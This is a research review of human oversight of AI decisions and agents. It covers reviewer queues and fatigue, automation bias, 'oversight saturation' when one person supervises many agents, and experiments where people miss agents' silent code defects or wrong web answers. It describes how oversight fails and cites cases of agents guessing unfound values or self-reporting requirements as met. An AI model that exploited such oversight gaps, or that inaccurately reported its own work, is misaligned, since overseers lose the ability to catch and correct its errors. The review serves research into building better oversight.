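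How much a delay matters depends on how long the decision stays useful. Suppose a decision is worthless after an hour and the reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive. In the standard queueing model, about 14% of cases miss the deadline when eight arrive per hour, and 61% miss it when 9.5 arrive per hour. The effect of a late decision also depends on the reviewer's role. If a judge must approve a defendant's release (in the loop), a late decision keeps him in jail. If the release goes ahead unless she intervenes (on the loop), a late decision comes after he is already out.

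*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, recommends human approval only if the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. It recommends keeping faster actions within limits that people set in advance. This is sensible, but the comparison should also count the time a case waits for review. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that staying in control requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and that someone able to do all three can still lose control if they have too little time to react.

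An organisation can hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models a team that receives only the cases an AI system leaves undecided. If the system gets 200 cases an hour and refers 10% of them, the team gets 20. If each reviewer can handle ten an hour, the team needs at least three, because two would have no spare capacity. When reviewers are scarce, the system refers fewer cases and allows more errors.

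*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers a cap on the work that reaches reviewers. A cap stops the institution from overloading them, but cases can still pile up waiting for review. If demand for review doubles every year and capacity stays the same, the share of cases reviewed has to halve every year, or the backlog will grow without limit.

### What hurrying does to the hit rate

A reviewer can also clear a backlog by spending less time on each case. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of an error surviving review falls quickly at first and then levels off, since some errors would escape any amount of checking. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error. In 2% of all drafts, the error is impossible to spot, and every three minutes of checking halves the number of other errors that remain. After six minutes, 4% of drafts still contain an error, compared with 6% after three minutes. Cutting the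 review from six minutes to three therefore lowers the hit rate from 60% to 40%.

At three minutes a case, the reviewer can handle twenty cases an hour. But if her false override rate is still 4%, the break-even error rate rises from 6.25% to about 9.1%, and her review reduces errors only from 10% to 9.6%.

A reviewer may have good reason to hurry, because every minute she spends on one draft delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo find that when the queue is long, a reviewer who weighs errors against delay should skip more drafts and spend less time on those she does check. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises the chance of error at which she starts checking from about 11% to 33%. She would then approve a draft with a 30% chance of error without examining it. These numbers depend on how much harm one assumes delay does, and a court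 that minded delay less would get more careful review.

### Choosing what to review

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and one reviewer has time to either check 100 carefully or skim them all. When she checks carefully, she catches 80% of the errors in the decisions she reviews and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. When she skims, she catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct decisions.

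| Use of the reviewer | Errors she sees | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of 100 random cases | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 47 |
| Careful review of 100 flagged cases that contain half the errors | 25 | 20 | 1 | about 31 |
| Skim of all 1,000 cases | 50 | 15 | 28 or 29 | about 64 |

Skimming leaves more errors than having no reviewer, but it is the only option that lets an organisation claim a person looked at every decision.

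If the 100 flagged cases contain *E* errors, careful review removes about 0.81 × *E* − 1 errors overall. Flagging beats random selection when *E* is above 5, which only requires that flagged cases be wrong more often than average. Halving the total number of errors is much harder, because 33 of the 50 errors must be among the flagged cases, or about two thirds of the errors in a tenth of the decisions. Even perfect flagging would leave ten or eleven errors, because the reviewer still misses a fifth of those she sees.

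Flags may also miss whole types of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of benefit cases in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Reviewers checked either only the cases an AI system had flagged or a mix of flagged and ordinary cases. When the system flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 25 did with the mix. When it flagged all of them, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because there were some types of error the system could not detect. This is a good reason to spend some review time on unflagged cases, even though a random case is less likely to contain an error.

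Sending more cases to the reviewer can backfire if she gets tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a set of 125 actions by coding agents that deliberately included many hard cases. Of these actions, 83 needed human approval or should never have run. Turan penalized letting through the worst actions 50 times as heavily as making a needless request for approval. When fatigue was ignored, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent the reviewer almost everything.

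Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When she had to review everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the filter sent her 64% of the actions, 42% did. With a reviewer who stayed fresh for 50 reviews, the best share to send was 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions instead of 39%. As Turan acknowledges, this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody had fitted to real reviewers. The simulation therefore doesn't justify a company sending 64% of actions for approval, but it does show how reviewing everything can be less safe than reviewing selectively once reviewers get tired.

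### Conditions for complementarity

The break-even rule compares reviewed decisions with the system's unreviewed decisions. Complementarity also requires the person and the system together to outperform the person alone, which is hard to guarantee.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) models a person and an AI system whose combined error rate on each kind of case lies somewhere between their individual rates. Under that assumption, the pair can outperform both the person alone and the system alone only if each is better than the other on some kind of case.

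Suppose 90% of bail cases are ordinary and 10% are unusual. An AI system is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, while a judge is right in 85% and 80%. Alone, the system is right in 91.5% of all cases and the judge in 84.5%. If the judge decides the unusual cases and leaves the rest to the system, together they are right in 93.5%. If she were right in only 55% of the unusual cases, she should leave those to the system too.

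She also has to recognise which cases are unusual. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study yes-or-no decisions in which a human and an AI both give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. Good probabilities from both sides therefore aren't enough to rule out such failures, though this doesn't mean the failures are common.

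The theorem does allow one kind of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. That role suits a reviewer well. It suggests that a judge should step in when a release condition requires taking a bus that doesn't exist, but be slower to override the system in a close case.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person who can adjust her own forecast using an AI system's forecast, but doesn't know exactly how good the system is. If she knew the system's quality, any new information in its forecast could help her. Since she doesn't, the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. When their errors are negatively correlated, so that she tends to guess too high where the system guesses too low, a cautious adjustment is certain to improve her forecasts on average.

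When the errors are positively correlated, the condition is stricter. Let *γ* be the largest plausible covariance between the expert's and the system's errors (how far they move together), and *δ* the smallest plausible covariance between the system's forecast and the truth. The expert can be sure of an improvement only if *γ* is less than *δ* times the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. A good expert, whose forecasts contain little noise, therefore has less to gain from a system that shares her mistakes. If only a tenth of the variation in her forecasts is noise, for example, *γ* must be less than a tenth of *δ*.

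In the forecasting and social science data that Byun and Wilder examined, human and language-model errors were positively correlated. Asking the language model to focus on what others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder model assistance rather than review, but shared mistakes should be at least as bad for review. A scientist who would have made the same statistical error as the system probably won't notice it when she checks the system's work.

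### Bainbridge's ironies

These models take the reviewer's ability as given. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself weakens that ability. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers think of human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails.

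Taking over from an automated system is hard because something has usually gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions and needs more skill than normal. But skills fade without practice, and someone who has spent years watching a machine may control the plant like a beginner. This loss of skill through reliance on automation is called deskilling. The operator may also lack a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that sense, but someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

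Watching for failures is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" to ask operators to judge the decisions of a machine that the organisation installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

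She thought alarms should handle routine monitoring, and that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

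Bainbridge's argument applies partly to courts and laboratories. A judge who edits AI drafts for ten years will have written few rulings from scratch, and a young scientist may never have analysed data without an agent. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants whose operators had learned the work before automation, because the next generation would lack their skills. But a judge seldom has to take over within seconds, and she can reread the file before she decides. Reviewing drafts also keeps her thinking about law, whereas an operator may watch a steady dial all night. Deskilling in these professions is therefore plausible, but probably slower and less complete than in a control room.

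*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures. Designers often treat variation in how people do their jobs as a fault to remove, but few of their solutions would work without people who adapt. If a court trains judges to follow a checklist so that their reviews are consistent, the judges may become less able to handle cases the checklist doesn't cover.

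### The cost of checking

A reviewer's speed depends on what she has to check. A formal mathematical proof is the easiest case, because a small program can verify every step, regardless of the proof's length or author. A person still has to confirm that the theorem, as written in the program's language, is the one she intended.

Research claims take much more work to check. A scientist can't detect contaminated samples by rerunning the statistics, and may have to repeat the experiment at close to its original cost. In law, confirming that a cited case exists is quick. Deciding whether it supports the argument requires reading it, and finding out whether the draft ignores a stronger opposing case means redoing much of the legal research.

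Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between software and law in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. Programs can test code, and its errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to judge a legal document. They add that agents are better at software partly because developers can train them on quick, reliable feedback. So agents tend to be weakest in the fields where their work is hardest to check.

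According to Bartolucci and Vivo, an AI draft saves human time only if the time to review it, plus the expected time to repair errors the review misses, is less than the time to do the task by hand. Suppose a legal memo takes an hour to write by hand, while an AI draft takes seconds to generate and 40 minutes to check. If one checked draft in ten still contains an error that takes three hours to repair, the AI draft takes 58 minutes of human time on average, which saves only two minutes.

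A reviewer can check less when errors are rare or do little harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. Its instructions counted a complete check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking everything was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The AI reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched near that rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, and people rarely get an accurate error rate in advance.

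Better tools can make checking faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which are rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster, depending on the legal requirement, although the time saving wasn't statistically significant for two requirements.

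Savings of this size matter a lot when a reviewer is near capacity. A reviewer who normally handles ten cases an hour would handle 13 to 15. If 9.5 cases arrived each hour, the average delay would fall from two hours to between 11 and 16 minutes. The comparison is between people with and without the tool, so it doesn't show that they would beat an AI system deciding alone.

### Oversight saturation

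The queue gets longer as one person reviews more agents. Suppose each agent asks for approval once every two hours and does other work while it waits, and the reviewer can handle ten requests an hour. With 16 agents, each request waits an average of half an hour for an answer. With 19 agents, the average is two hours, and with 20 the reviewer can no longer keep up, even though the company may see each added agent as a small expansion.

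Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can meaningfully review. They warn that it can go unnoticed for a long time before it causes a visible failure. Approvals still come through, and might even speed up as the reviewer stops reading.

Reviewers also tend to need more time per request as the number of agents rises. Mitchell and colleagues note that someone who approves an agent's steps has to remember its goal, its plan, its current state and what it has already done. Reid and colleagues add that when several agents divide the planning among themselves, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. A reviewer who returns to an agent after two hours has to reconstruct all this before judging the request, much like Bainbridge's operator who takes over without having followed what the plant was doing.

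Reid and colleagues would set a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. If requests exceeded it, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. These measures follow from the queue model. The main difficulty is probably commercial, since the company bought the agents to get more done and the limit makes them wait.

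### Where the assumptions fail

The simplest models assume that reviewers' errors are independent of the system's and of each other's. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, only 16% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40% get past both, and the second reviewer adds only her own false overrides. Two reviewers with the same training, reading the same persuasive draft, are probably somewhere in between. Filters that flag cases for review can share reviewers' blind spots too, since a case the system gets wrong with high confidence may get past both the filter and the reviewer.

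Another common assumption is that a reviewer's skill stays fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for dividing cases between people and AI systems for assuming this. It mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. In the paper's model, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as the work accumulates. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% and declines towards 70%. A program that took this pattern into account when assigning images outperformed methods that ignored it. But the human decisions were simulated with the same kind of fatigue curve, so the result doesn't establish how real radiologists tire.

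Reviewers also respond to their past experience with a system's advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways in which a judge's willingness to follow a risk score could change. She may follow it more if she sees it in more cases, less if it labels more defendants high-risk than she can act on, and less after seeing it make mistakes. These are hypotheses drawn from psychology and economics. If they are right, a trial that shows a judge the score in half of her cases may not predict what she will do when she sees it in all of them.

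The same problem affects the break-even rule, which treats *e*, *h* and *f* as independent. If the reviewer becomes less attentive as the system improves, *h* falls along with *e*, and review stops helping sooner than the rule predicts. A run of visible errors may have the opposite effect, leading the reviewer to catch more mistakes but also overturn more correct decisions.

An organisation can track some of this by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and Reid and colleagues both recommend this. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Planting only a few errors, and revealing them as tests soon afterwards, might avoid that problem. But planted errors would measure only the hit rate. To estimate false overrides,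 the organisation would also need cases where it knows the system was right, and there may be very few of these in bail decisions or the choice of a research question.

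## Laboratory experiments on people who review AI decisions

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the cases and know the right answers, so they can count how many of an AI system's mistakes people catch and how many of its right answers people wrongly change. Most such experiments test how well people decide with an AI system's help, but the results are still relevant to review if the experimenters also record how well the system would have done alone.

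Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. To put very different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

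On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). So AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to let the better of the two work alone.

Whether a reviewer helps depends heavily on whether people or the AI system are better at the task. When people alone outperformed the system, the combination of the two did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the system alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the system (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations, so in the second case their decisions usually made the results worse.

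Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI system on different tasks. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the system was right about 73% of the time, people alone about 55% and people working with the system about 69%. If participants corrected 30% of the system's mistakes, they must also have changed about 17% of its right answers to wrong ones. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the system 90%, so participants must have corrected at least 63% of the system's mistakes.

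Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's doubt that people can judge a machine that decides better than they do.

Performance also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 comparisons this gain could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Editing a draft opinion may therefore suit a judge and an AI system better than granting or refusing bail. But results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular court.

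The pool ends in mid-2023, and about 85% of its comparisons involved a choice between fixed options. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 with language-model agents give people a different task. The agent produces finished code, or an answer with a long record of its steps, and the person has to work out whether it contains errors before correcting them. When experimenters set the agent's error rate in advance, the results can't update the pooled averages, but they help explain the losses by showing how often people miss errors.

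### The power to change a recommendation

In autumn 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict from short profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. According to *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, the students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another human. The two estimates were almost identical for each profile, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

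Students who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Letting students adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the estimates less accurate overall. For the model's estimates, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

The students were also less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did, they changed it by less. A useful reviewer would correct large errors more often and by more. But the students saw only a short profile, so the experiment provides little evidence about a judge who knows something the system doesn't, such as that no bus runs to the supervising officer's building. It does suggest that letting people change a system's estimates can make them more willing to accept the system without improving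 its decisions.

### Correcting discrimination

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first recruited 528 people as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. The applicants also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, as a stand-in for creditworthiness.

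The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair system and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which system had produced them, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of the applicants that professional chose had performed.

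The professionals followed both systems equally. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias towards Germans remained. With the generic system, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. A plain warning that the system discriminated didn't stop it from influencing them.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), writing for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, but it compares professionals who saw the AI's grades with professionals who decided alone, so it doesn't show that the professionals made the generic system's choices worse. Those who saw the grades followed them only weakly, choosing an applicant whose overall grade was two points higher only about 55% of the time. Their choices were therefore probably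 less biased against women than the generic system's would have been. They were also less profitable, since most professionals would have earned more by always following either system.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. So a reviewer who notices discrimination may leave it alone because she thinks correcting it isn't her job, which better explanations wouldn't change.

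### Rare errors

A good AI system makes few mistakes, and older research on attention suggests that people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images that imitated airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

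In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and several colleagues found that when targets were rare, people mainly wanted more evidence before they reported one. Rarity didn't make targets harder to distinguish. The break-even rule sometimes favours such reluctance when errors are rare, but at an airport it is dangerous because a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search.

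A machine's failures can be harder to notice when it performs steadily. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They noticed 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job.

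More recent reviews suggest that the pattern extends to AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It cites earlier findings that people trust automation more when it is more accurate and rely on it more when its output is harder to verify. Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, if that task is mentally demanding. In-Mind's article adds that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate output as AI systems become more advanced.

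How often the AI is wrong matters for interpreting any experiment on review. If half of its answers are wrong, participants know or soon learn to be suspicious. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases would probably catch a smaller share of its errors than the same person would in the laboratory.

### Time pressure

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to predict whether students would pass a course. The researchers showed participants an AI system's prediction and varied how many seconds they had to answer. With more time, participants disagreed more often with the system's wrong predictions. This fits the assumption in queueing models that hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of errors.

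Romeo and Conti likewise cite time pressure and workload as conditions that make automation bias more likely, because people move their attention elsewhere. But participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment made each decision in seconds, which is very different from legal or scientific work. The results support the claim that time pressure increases automation bias, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors a court would let through if it halved a judge's time per draft.

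### Reviewing the work of agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another third, its code passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect, such as a failure in an unusual case. In the remaining tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

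Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, a hit rate of 39%. At that rate, reviewing an agent that is wrong 5% of the time reduces errors only if the reviewer spoils less than about 2% of its correct work. The hit rate varied by defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different average.

Participants who missed defects mostly didn't know it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect. These thoroughness ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing people.

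Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed. This suggests that a company can't count on its staff becoming good reviewers simply by working with agents.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of this difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it, so it doesn't prove that longer review would have caught the rest. Participants also spent 62% of their time without typing when they succeeded, against 43% when they failed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably distinguished success from failure. A manager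 who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could reward those who miss more defects.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people find mistakes in an agent's record of its steps. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

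In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, including one to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task were wrong. Six times, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. Participants could open every step and screenshot, but many found the record long and repetitive.

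The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, since a sensible list of steps doesn't show whether the agent carried them out properly.

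For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of only two correct judgments out of 48.

The study's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The whole gain came from two right answers that they rejected only with the old interface. When participants did find an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but with so few people this difference could be chance.

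The new interface also seemed to make people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at an average of 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The confidence interval only just excludes the possibility of no effect, so another twelve participants might not show the same increase. Still, a row of green ticks could plausibly reassure people, especially as the interface ticked every requirement that the agent itself had recorded as met.

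In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents while the agents worked on live websites. The study compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not bring equally strong gains in people's success at stopping such actions once they became visible. Participants' interventions also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure. These results favour putting some of a person's effort into the plan, because being able to stop the agent is of little use to people who don't see when to intervene.

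### Remedies

Researchers have tested remedies on such different tasks that the remedies can't be ranked precisely. Explanations of the AI system's output haven't reliably improved accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, or of showing the system's confidence, on how well people and AI performed together. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust.

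Repeated experience doesn't always help people catch an algorithm's mistakes. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants couldn't identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment, possibly the same one, in which people failed to learn to ignore poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also describes people who succeeded, such as child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice and users who spotted chatbots' factual errors. Perhaps they could check the AI's output against what they already knew.

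Explaining a specific problem with the AI system may help reviewers more. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole in fictional cases based on American criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone.

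The chart itself may have done little to make decisions fairer. Daish and colleagues had balanced the recommendations in advance, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the same kind of recommendations did without it. They also generated the bias figures at random. The experiment therefore shows that fair advice with a warning can make lay people's decisions fairer, but not that a warning helps them correct unfair advice.

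*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more direct aid for people who delegate work. It argues that raw records of an agent's actions don't ensure effective oversight, and recommends organising them around what the user asked for, with evidence such as screenshots or short replays. The recommendation is sensible, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface did much of this, and participants did not catch more errors.

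Making people think before they accept advice has better support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to use an AI system's help to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and others saw it only on request. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed a suggestion with an explanation. But participants tended to dislike the designs that most reduced overreliance.

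Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation is practical for a bail ruling, and some judges already do it. It makes much less sense when an agent has written a thousand lines of code, because the reviewer would have to do most of the work herself. A scientist could perhaps write down the result she expects before reading the agent's analysis, though that is a weaker version of what Buçinca and colleagues tested.

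Alerts can direct a reviewer's attention to an error only if the system detects it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily identified faulty code when the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. The defects they missed were those that triggered no warning. Ou (2026) cites a test in which requests for confirmation at selected steps cut completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them. However, reviewers could work faster and prefer these requests without catching more errors.

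Some evidence supports planting errors for reviewers to find, at least as practice. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people viewed short bursts of images in which targets were common and were told whether each answer was right. Afterwards, they were more willing to report targets, even when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Several other attempts to increase this willingness had failed. The feedback may matter as much as the extra targets.

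Seeing an AI agent fail may affect reviewers only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that is typical, planted errors would have to be very frequent to keep reviewers alert. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. The visible failures also openly alerted participants to a problem, whereas planted errors test whether people notice one by themselves.

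In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) warned some participants about automation bias before they used a flight simulator. The warning made them less likely to follow wrong automated instructions, but they still missed events that the automation didn't mention. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of mistake. The EU requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but these results suggest that awareness may not make a judge notice what a draft leaves out.

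Showing people real failures may work better than telling them about bias. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of an automated aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more, though still not completely. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Everyone got this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement. Participants' confidence didn't match their results any better afterward.

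### Short tasks, known answers and paid volunteers

Most of these experiments lasted no more than two hours. None could test whether people lose skills after years of relying on AI, or how approving requests from the same agent every day for six months affects a reviewer. Long experience could also help reviewers. A judge who has read hundreds of drafts from one system may learn its typical mistakes, which no participant could do in six tasks.

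Experimenters need tasks with right answers so they can score them, which excludes much of what makes a domain dynamic. Even simple web tasks were hard to score. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant noticed that an agent had found only five of six relevant recipes but considered that good enough. Others changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. The researchers therefore limited the later studies to questions they could mark right or wrong. A scientist reviewing a research proposal can't limit herself to such questions, because deciding what counts as a good answer is part of her job.

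Paid volunteers face different incentives from real reviewers, and it isn't obvious whether they do better or worse. Their mistakes harm nobody, which may make them careless, but knowing that they are being watched may make them more careful. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study wore glasses that recorded their gaze. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, many participants used the browser to do the agent's task themselves, and several said they wanted an easier way to check its work because they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

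These problems affect comparisons between randomly assigned conditions less than they affect the rates themselves. If people catch more errors with one interface than another in an experiment, they may also do so at work, even if the rates are different. But a court or a laboratory can't predict its own reviewers' hit rate from the 39% found among 36 programmers. Even the Joint Research Centre's professionals, who had relevant jobs, were choosing people for their ability to add up numbers or their willingness to pay back money in a game.

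Many experiments also start after the AI system has finished its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some of this earlier effort prevents problems. An experiment that starts with finished code measures only the errors people miss, not the errors they would have prevented by giving the agent a better plan.

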